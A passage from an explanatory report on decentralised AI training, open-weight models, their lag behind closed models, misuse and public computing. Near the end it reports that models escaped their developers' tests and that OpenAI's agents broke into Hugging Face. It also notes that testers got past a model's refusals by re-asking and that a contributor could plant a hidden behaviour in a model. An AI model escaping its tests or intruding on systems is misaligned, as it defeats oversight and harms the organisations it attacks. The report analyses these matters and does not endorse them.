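and a trillion tokens would take about 140 years. Pluralis Research's Protocol Models restrict the activations to a small range of patterns, which makes them up to 100 times smaller, Epoch AI reports. That would bring the 140 years down to less than a year and a half, and several chains could work side by side. Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion weights in this way and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers. The design also means that no participant needs to hold all the weights, which affects who can control the finished model.

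### Letting most machines write answers

After the main training, developers often improve a model through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In its simplest form, the signal for each answer is

advantage = its score − average score of the group

If two of four answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.5. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

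Writing the answers takes most of the machine time, but each machine needs little contact with the others because it sends back only text. Prime Intellect relied on this in INTELLECT-2, where more than 800 machines helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. The run discarded any group of answers to the same question that all received the same score. The machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights.

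The answer-writing machines must still download new weights from time to time. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning lets the machines keep working during the download, using weights that are often two to five updates old.

This approach spreads the computing work much more widely than control over the model. In INTELLECT-2, a smaller set of machines still adjusted the weights, and the starting model came from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setup for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

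### What each extra site costs

The more sites train separately, the further their copies drift apart between exchanges and the less useful the average becomes. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of different sizes with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight sites, keeping the total amount of data the same. For models with 2.4 billion weights, the loss (lower is better) was 2.326 with ordinary training, 2.317 with DiLoCo on one site and 2.351 with DiLoCo on eight. At 10 billion weights, DiLoCo beat ordinary training by about 0.2% on two sites but did about 0.3% worse on four.

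They summarised the results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N weights trained at M sites:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

The exponents look tiny, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that small differences are expensive to make up. A developer could compensate for the extra sites with a larger model and proportionally more data, so that compute grows with the square of N. The extra compute required is then

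M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ M^0.24

or about 1.6 times for eight sites. Epoch AI, using the same experiments, estimates 1.5 times. It then assumes that each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the cost by 1.5 again:

extra compute ≈ 1.5^(log₈ M) ≈ M^0.195

For 10,000 sites this gives a factor of six, while the formula from Charles and colleagues gives almost nine.

Both numbers are very uncertain, because 10,000 sites is 1,250 times the largest number in the experiments. Charles and colleagues tested eight sites only on models with up to 2.4 billion weights, and four sites on models with 4 and 10 billion. The penalty also shrank as models grew. For eight sites, the same conversion from loss to compute gives a factor of about 2.2 at 35 million weights and 1.3 at 2.4 billion. If that trend continues, Epoch AI's estimate could be too pessimistic for very large models.

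When Douillard and colleagues went from eight sites to 64 in their 2023 experiments, each site did as much work as before, so total compute and data rose eightfold. Perplexity barely improved, from 15.02 to 14.96, so most of the added compute was wasted. The model was small and had already seen a lot of text, so it may have had little left to learn. Dividing a batch among too many sites also leaves each with too little work. Spread over 10,000 sites, the 63 million tokens in Epoch AI's example leave each with only about 6,300 per step, which a fast server would finish almost at once and then have to wait.

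### How the internet-trained models compare

In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens at up to 14 sites with eight H100 chips each. The run used DiLoCo, and the sites exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. They worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then stopped to synchronise. Lidin and colleagues report that this pause lasted 8.3 minutes, while Epoch AI reports 7. With the longer pause, the chips spent 82% of their time computing.

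Covenant-72B is more than seven times as large. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues tested both models alongside Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research's network, and models trained on conventional clusters. The table gives results from three of their seven tests, with compute calculated as six operations per weight per token. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects.

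| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8 × 10²² | 45.1% | 76.2% | 41.7% |
| Consilience, 40B | Internet | 3 × 10²³ | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 5 × 10²³ | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| K2, 65B | One cluster | 5 × 10²³ | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
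| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8 × 10²³ | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, though LLaMA-2-7B was trained with about 40% more compute. Consilience was trained with almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every test, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing among four answers. A competitor tested Consilience, using an early version from a project that is still under way.

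Covenant-72B scored higher than K2, its closest match in compute, on three tests and lower on four. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that nothing was lost by training over the internet. Covenant's developers could use newer and better-filtered text than Meta had for LLaMA-2, which came out in 2023, and they finished the training with higher-quality data. Better data may have hidden a loss in quality from the slow connections. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. To measure the loss, someone would have to train the same 72-billion-weight model on the same data in a single cluster, which would be expensive.

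#### Time and work lost in the Covenant run

Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so Lidin and colleagues estimate that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They assume that each participant had at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, but 70 seconds seems too short at those speeds. Even after 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion weights is about 16 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. The chips would then be computing a little over 60% of the time. The 70 seconds would make more sense if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, but then the participant would need a connection of several gigabits per second.

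The run also discarded about 30% of the updates that participants submitted. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the organisers had to guard against people who sent useless or copied updates to collect the cryptocurrency reward. A *validator* tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, as it should if the participant had trained on it. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round, but the validator accepted updates from only 16.9 of them. Some of the surplus was deliberate, so that others could step in when a participant dropped out.

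Open participation did not remove central control either. The validator decided whose updates counted, and every update passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. When progress stalled late in the run, the organisers reduced the size of the outer updates to restart it.

### Google's version for unreliable chips

Google has developed DiLoCo further for its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which groups of chips, called learners, no longer wait for one another, so if one fails, the others keep training. A central synchroniser collects fragments of the model from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to fragments from learners that have processed more text, and sends back the combined version.

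The Google team tested the system on a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, using eight learners. They simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. The decoupled system kept 88% of its computing time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and later return to full size. Quality was nearly the same, with average scores of 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 and 59.4 on image tests. The two methods also performed similarly at 9 billion weights, the largest size the team tried.

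The results were more mixed after further training for use as an assistant. Without simulated failures, the decoupled model scored higher than the ordinary one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison used only one model of each kind.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model with 2 billion weights on two types of chip that ran at different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, 84% of the computing time was productive. When it went ahead as soon as one was ready, no time was lost, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. When it gave the others a short grace period, the score rose to 37.0 and no learner was left idle.

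This solves a problem that volunteer networks also have, since their machines differ in speed and drop out without warning. But Google owned all the chips in these experiments, and the same methods let it add older chips or spare capacity at distant sites to its own training runs.

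## How much computing power decentralised networks can gather

Google can assign its own chips to a training run, but the organisers of a decentralised network have to persuade other people to lend theirs, so efficient training methods achieve little if too few people join.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs to train a model from scratch had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, such as Grok 4. It also reported that the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's frontier data centre in Atlanta, which ran at 3 × 10²⁰.

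Templar later produced Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026. Its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, still only about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 but was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, although many developers keep their compute secret. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that trend held, the largest models of December 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he may not be impartial, but the test scores support his view.

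No later decentralised run with a known compute total appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026), which sells decentralised AI infrastructure, claims the record for a 107-billion-weight model it trained in July 2025, but it bases the claim on the number of weights, not compute.

Epoch AI's figure for Templar's speed is probably too high. According to Lidin and colleagues, an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and each took 30 steps with 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. Together they processed about 200 million tokens per round. A round lasted 1,270 seconds, including the time for communication, so the network's speed was

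6 × 72 billion × 200 million ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

That is more than 4,000 times slower than the Atlanta site. Epoch AI's figure is close to the theoretical maximum of 200 B200 chips working with 8-bit numbers, whereas for Atlanta, Epoch AI assumes that the chips reach only 30% of their maximum.

The data centres have also grown. Epoch AI put the Atlanta site at 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and later projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million by July 2026. Relative to the data centres, a network that stayed the same size would have shrunk by about two-thirds.

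### How long catching up would take

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year. With the frontier growing fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, and the time needed to close it is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives a gap of 1,700 between Grok 4 and Nous Research's Consilience, so the difference may be due to rounding.

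| Decentralised growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 4× | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 20× | 5× | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 20× | 6× | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 14× | 5× | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 10× | 5× | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 5× | 5× | Never | Never |

Varying frontier growth across Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year changes the answer by only a year or so. The decentralised growth rate matters more and is less certain. A 600,000-fold increase is twentyfold a year if it took about four and a half years, but only fourteenfold a year if it took five. Recent growth has been much slower. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as the version of Consilience that Nous released in 2025. Records rise unevenly, so one small increase doesn't prove that the trend has ended.

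### Where the chips could come from

Even at the growth rates Epoch AI gives, decentralised runs would catch up only around the end of 2030 or in 2031. Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing so fast. It estimates how large they could get by comparing them with two existing networks and the world's stock of chips.

**Volunteers.** Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. During the Covid pandemic it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If a training run could use all of that for 100 days, it would amount to

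2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is comparable to GPT-4's training compute and above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but about 1/24 of Grok 4's training compute. The estimate is optimistic, because Folding@home's computers work on separate jobs and don't have to wait for one another. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold.

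Bitcoin has attracted investment in computing hardware by paying people to run machines that compete to add records to its ledger. Epoch AI estimated that the network's equipment is worth almost $30 billion, based on a capacity of 943 exahashes per second and a cost of $30 million for each exahash per second. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the computation used to train Grok 4.

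Bitcoin-mining machines can't train models, so the comparison only indicates how much people might invest. It also doesn't guarantee that the computing power would have many owners. The cost estimate comes from IREN, a company that mines bitcoin at industrial sites. In November 2025 IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract to supply AI computing to Microsoft. A decentralised network would have to outbid customers like Microsoft for computing power.

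**Idle chips.** The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1% of them were free for 100 days, at 30% of their 8-bit maximum they could supply

157,000 × 6 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is more than Grok 4 needed. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity is really idle. Five companies own most of the chips, and they can use spare hours for their own models or rent them out.

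From the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, partly by lasting longer. Catching up in five years would require growth of

20⁵ = 3.2 million times

Growing twentyfold a year, the networks would use up even the 5,000-fold allowance in 2.8 years. The frontier would still be about 20 times ahead, and the gap would then widen again. Epoch AI says the current growth could last three to six years, but that seems to be a mistake, because those numbers result from using the fourfold rate at which the gap closes instead of the twentyfold rate at which decentralised runs grow.

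Chip production also limits how fast a network can grow. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. To grow twentyfold a year, a network would have to increase its share of the world's chips about eightfold every year, unless it trained for longer. Templar's 200 or so chips were roughly 0.003% of the world's stock, and five years of eightfold increases would take that share to nearly 100%. Frontier developers can't grow faster than chip production forever either, and if they slow down, a challenger wouldn't need to grow as fast to catch up.

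The Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, interviewed 36 people who build or study them. It concluded in October 2026 that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist for everything else. It also argued that these alternatives don't need to match frontier AI to be useful.

### What contributors get

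Folding@home's volunteers donate their computing time, as did the five million people who helped SETI@home search radio signals for signs of alien life. Gensyn's *GPT@home* points out that donors pay all the costs themselves, which keeps such projects smaller than commercial ones. Gensyn has an interest in this argument because it sells decentralised training, but the argument is good. Many people can lend a home computer overnight, but joining Covenant-72B takes at least eight B200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and few people can donate that much.

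Templar paid its participants in tokens, which they could sell. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that divides newly created TAO tokens among subnets working on different AI tasks. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Bittensor halved its daily issue to 3,600 TAO in December 2025, and that a subnet receives new TAO only if more money flows into it than out. Participants' income therefore depends on investors buying tokens, whether or not anyone uses the model.

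At about $290 per token, the price in April 2026, the daily issue was worth around $1 million. If renting a B200 costs $4 an hour, a price assumed here for illustration, the entire issue would pay for

$1 million ÷ ($4 × 24 hours) ≈ 10,400 chips

That is about 2% of the capacity projected for Colossus 2. Bittensor also has to divide the money among up to 128 subnets. Covenant AI's team acknowledged that token prices and the cost of B200 chips left participants little room to improve their work, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*.

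Pluralis Research wants to give contributors a share of the finished model. That share has value only if customers have to pay for the model, so it matters that no participant holds all the weights and can give them away. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer article by an advocate of decentralised AI, describes how Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights in June 2026 on thousands of chips, including those in gaming computers. The group was far broader than Covenant's 70 or so participants, but its model was much smaller. Contributors also have to pay for their electricity right away, even though the model may never have customers.

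### Catching faulty and dishonest work

Some SETI@home participants cheated even though the project paid nothing. Prime Intellect and Nous Research avoided much of this problem in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience by admitting only approved participants. Templar let anyone with the hardware join and relied on its validator's tests instead.

Checking every update in full would have been too slow, so the validator tested only a sample in each round. It combined the results over time into a ranking, like chess ratings, so that one lucky or unlucky test mattered less. It also ran quicker checks on all participants to see whether they were active and working from the current version of the model.

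The network also adjusted the size of each update to match the median. Without this, if 19 participants sent updates of size 1 and another sent one of size 50, that one would supply

50 ÷ (19 + 50) ≈ 72%

of the total. These tests work well against lazy or broken contributions. They are weaker against a participant who does honest training but also teaches the model a hidden behaviour, because the update would still improve its predictions on ordinary text.

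### Who makes the rules

Covenant AI chose the design of Covenant-72B, its training text and the way the validator scored contributions. Participants could accept these choices or leave. Nous made similar decisions for Consilience. The organisers of a decentralised run thus have much of the control that a conventional developer has over a model, although Covenant AI gave up control over later use by publishing the weights.

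Bittensor had power over Covenant AI in turn. When Covenant AI left the network on 9 April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running Bittensor alone. Three people hold the keys needed to approve network upgrades, and Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled all three, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off Covenant's token rewards, interfered with its discussion channels and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

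Steeves replied that he had no power to stop rewards. He said that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets, and that this changed their rewards just as any other investor's sale would. He acknowledged temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the group of three, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

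Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the undisputed facts show concentrated power. Three people could approve upgrades for the whole network, and a large investor could reduce a project's income by selling. Covenant AI's best protection was that it could leave and anyone could keep using its published model. Investors fared worse because TAO fell 15% within two hours.

Steeves then rebuilt Templar's old subnet under the name Teutonic. According to TAO Daily, participants compete to improve on the current best model, and whoever has the best model receives all the rewards. This gathers computing power less effectively than Templar did, because the losers' work doesn't go into the winning model. Steeves promised a model with a trillion weights. If it used every weight for every token and were trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, it would take about 250 times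 as much compute as Covenant-72B. The subnet has since produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion weights.

Prime Intellect has become a more conventional company. Under30CEO's *AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up With Prime Intellect's Raise* reports that it raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation from investors including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. It now rents out computing power and sells tools for training models and running agents. This gives customers another supplier, but one partly owned by Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes using more than 2,000 agents on the company's own platform to rewrite one of its products. The agents used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

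### Many sites, one owner

Large companies can spread a training run across the country without recruiting any contributors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would use ten gigawatts and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

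The sites would exchange data at every step, as in ordinary training, over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, as much as 100 million home connections uploading at 60 Mbps. A step would take almost 5 seconds of computing and an exchange about 0.22 seconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at

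$290 million for fibre + $120 million for switches = $410 million

The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion. Epoch AI expects that companies would still prefer a single large campus if they could get enough electricity, because links between distant sites can fail and building in several states requires more permits.

Spreading a company's project across many sites leaves the same managers in control and may also weaken an existing check. A state can stop a project by refusing a permit for its only campus, but if the project has 23 sites, refusing one removes only about 4% of it.

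A regulator could still monitor such a company. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz note in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one split across several sites. Officials could track these companies' chip purchases, and long fibre routes would be hard to build in secret. Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because sites that mainly generate answers can work with much slower links.

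## Open-weight models and publicly owned computing

Decentralised networks try to distribute the training itself, but their models have so far been small. A developer can spread AI faster by training a model on its own cluster and publishing the weights. Governments can also buy chips and let researchers and small companies use them.

### What a release gives away

A company that downloads a model's weights can run it on machines it controls. Nobody else sees the company's data, and no supplier can raise the price or switch the model off. Customers of a closed model don't have this protection. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. A company with the weights can also retrain the model for its own purposes, and researchers can study how it works internally.

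A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, because other people already have copies, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes.

Most developers keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what it learned from. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed enough about its data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Developers also keep the chips, staff and money needed to train a successor, and they alone decide whether to train one and whether to publish it.

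Open weights put pressure on prices because any cloud company can offer the same model. Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall in AI prices, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Customers still spend most of their money on closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models took 96% of revenue between May and September 2025.

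### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its composite index and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of them. This rule is lenient, and the lag would be six months if the open model's own score had to be higher than the older leader's. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

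The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The result also doesn't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep up a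 long plan.

Later figures don't show a clear trend. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability and found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day for every day without a better open model.

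The choice of tests also affects the estimated gap. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI warns that its own method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models they haven't released.

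The top-ranked model changes about every seven weeks, so a four-month lag puts the best open model two or three leaders behind. That hardly matters for summarising contracts, so the open model limits what a closed developer can charge for such work. But it doesn't help someone who has to defend a network against the newest model.

### Who can run a trillion weights

A model must fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The space it needs is

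memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, it needs

1,050 ÷ 80 ≈ 13.1, so at least 14 chips

That is for the weights alone. The chips also need room for the text they are working on, and servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice the operator would use at least two servers with 16. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a price assumed for illustration, running the model all year costs

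16 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $420,000

Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the memory needed but could make the model's output worse. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part.

The newest open models are larger still. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight, and Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it to customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading closed model on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

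A large company, a university or a government department can run a leading open model itself. Most other people have to use a smaller model or pay a cloud company to run the leading one. If they pay, the cloud company can see their data and cut them off, but they can take the same model to a competitor. Those who run the model themselves would also escape a token tax.

### Who pays, and what happens when they change their minds

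Companies usually publish weights because it helps them sell something else. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run its Qwen models on their own machines also need its cloud for larger jobs (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). Amazon sells cloud computing too, and many users of a model as large as Ergo will run it in a cloud. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give away its Llama models without losing sales.

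A company's reasons for releasing open-weight models can disappear. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 it offered its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a service. People who had built on Llama kept their copies, but Meta gave them no open flagship to replace it.

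Alibaba has changed course several times on whether to publish its models' weights. Users had downloaded its Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026, but Alibaba had already begun to keep its strongest models closed in September 2025. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this, and Z.ai's release of a closed model in spring 2026, to a shortage of money. Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones, and the state had offered them little support. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that Alibaba promised in August to publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its next flagship model without publishing the weights.

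The Chinese government may soon have a say as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the largest models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the rules would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) instead describes size, ranking and training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP as separate grounds for control. On that reading, a model the size of Kimi K3 would be covered whatever data it was trained on.

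China's Commerce Ministry says the proposed export controls on AI technology would exempt technology already in the public domain, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Companies must register such exports in advance under a requirement that took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A commentary in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of models but is not doing so now.

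Chinese developers supply nearly all the up-to-date open models, so one government could slow the supply for everyone. Ergo is an American alternative, but it lags the Chinese models by about three months.

### The misuse objection

Criminals can download the weights too. The developer of a closed model can watch for attacks, ban users and repair its safeguards, whereas anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A full attempt on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with the DeepSeek model.

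Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about GLM-5.3, though it competes with the model's developer, Z.ai.

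Defenders of open weights reply that victims need these models as much as attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

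Closed weights did not prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, because the models involved escaped from their own developers' tests. If only closed models can find serious software flaws, their developers decide who can fix those flaws first. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work, while everyone else had to wait.

The objection is strong for hacking and biological weapons, where one success can do great harm, and weak for the ordinary work that most people do with AI. Developers can try to remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of a Chinese AI safety company, who thinks leaving dangerous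 material out of training is worthwhile but can't remove the risk completely. The lag also gives defenders who have access to closed models some months to repair their systems with them, but hospitals that take years to replace old software will need longer.

### Public computers

A government that owns computers can decide who uses them and doesn't have to make a profit. The four best-known public computing programmes are at very different stages.

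| Programme | Chips | Budget | Who gets access | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | About 100,000 planned at each of four or five sites | €20 billion, much of it private | Mainly paying customers, with some time for public users | Planned; legal basis adopted in January 2026 |
| US National AI Research Resource | No large cluster of its own; shares of existing supercomputers and donated cloud credits | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years; the pilot has had far less | American researchers and teachers, by application | Pilot since January 2024 |
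| California's CalCompute | None in the founding law, which orders a plan | None in the founding law | Free or low-cost use intended for researchers and the public | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, its largest machine | £225 million for Isambard-AI | British researchers and some companies, by application | Isambard-AI fully since July 2025 |
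| For comparison: New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | About 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Roughly $30 billion for a site of one gigawatt | Anthropic | Since 2025 |

Isambard-AI was one of the most powerful public AI machines in Europe when it opened, and New Carlisle had about 55 times its capacity by the end of that year. If the British government gave the whole machine to a single project, and the chips reached 30% of their 8-bit maximum, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take

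5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 150 million seconds, or almost five years

A gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would come close to New Carlisle's end-of-2025 capacity. By the time a gigafactory opens, the largest private sites will be several times bigger. Amazon expects to invest more every six weeks than the whole €20 billion.

Governments are not always reliable sponsors. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It revived the Edinburgh supercomputer the next year with £750 million.

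### Apertus

Switzerland has used a public computer to train a public model. In September 2025 two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had refused such use. By the usual rule, the larger version took

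6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

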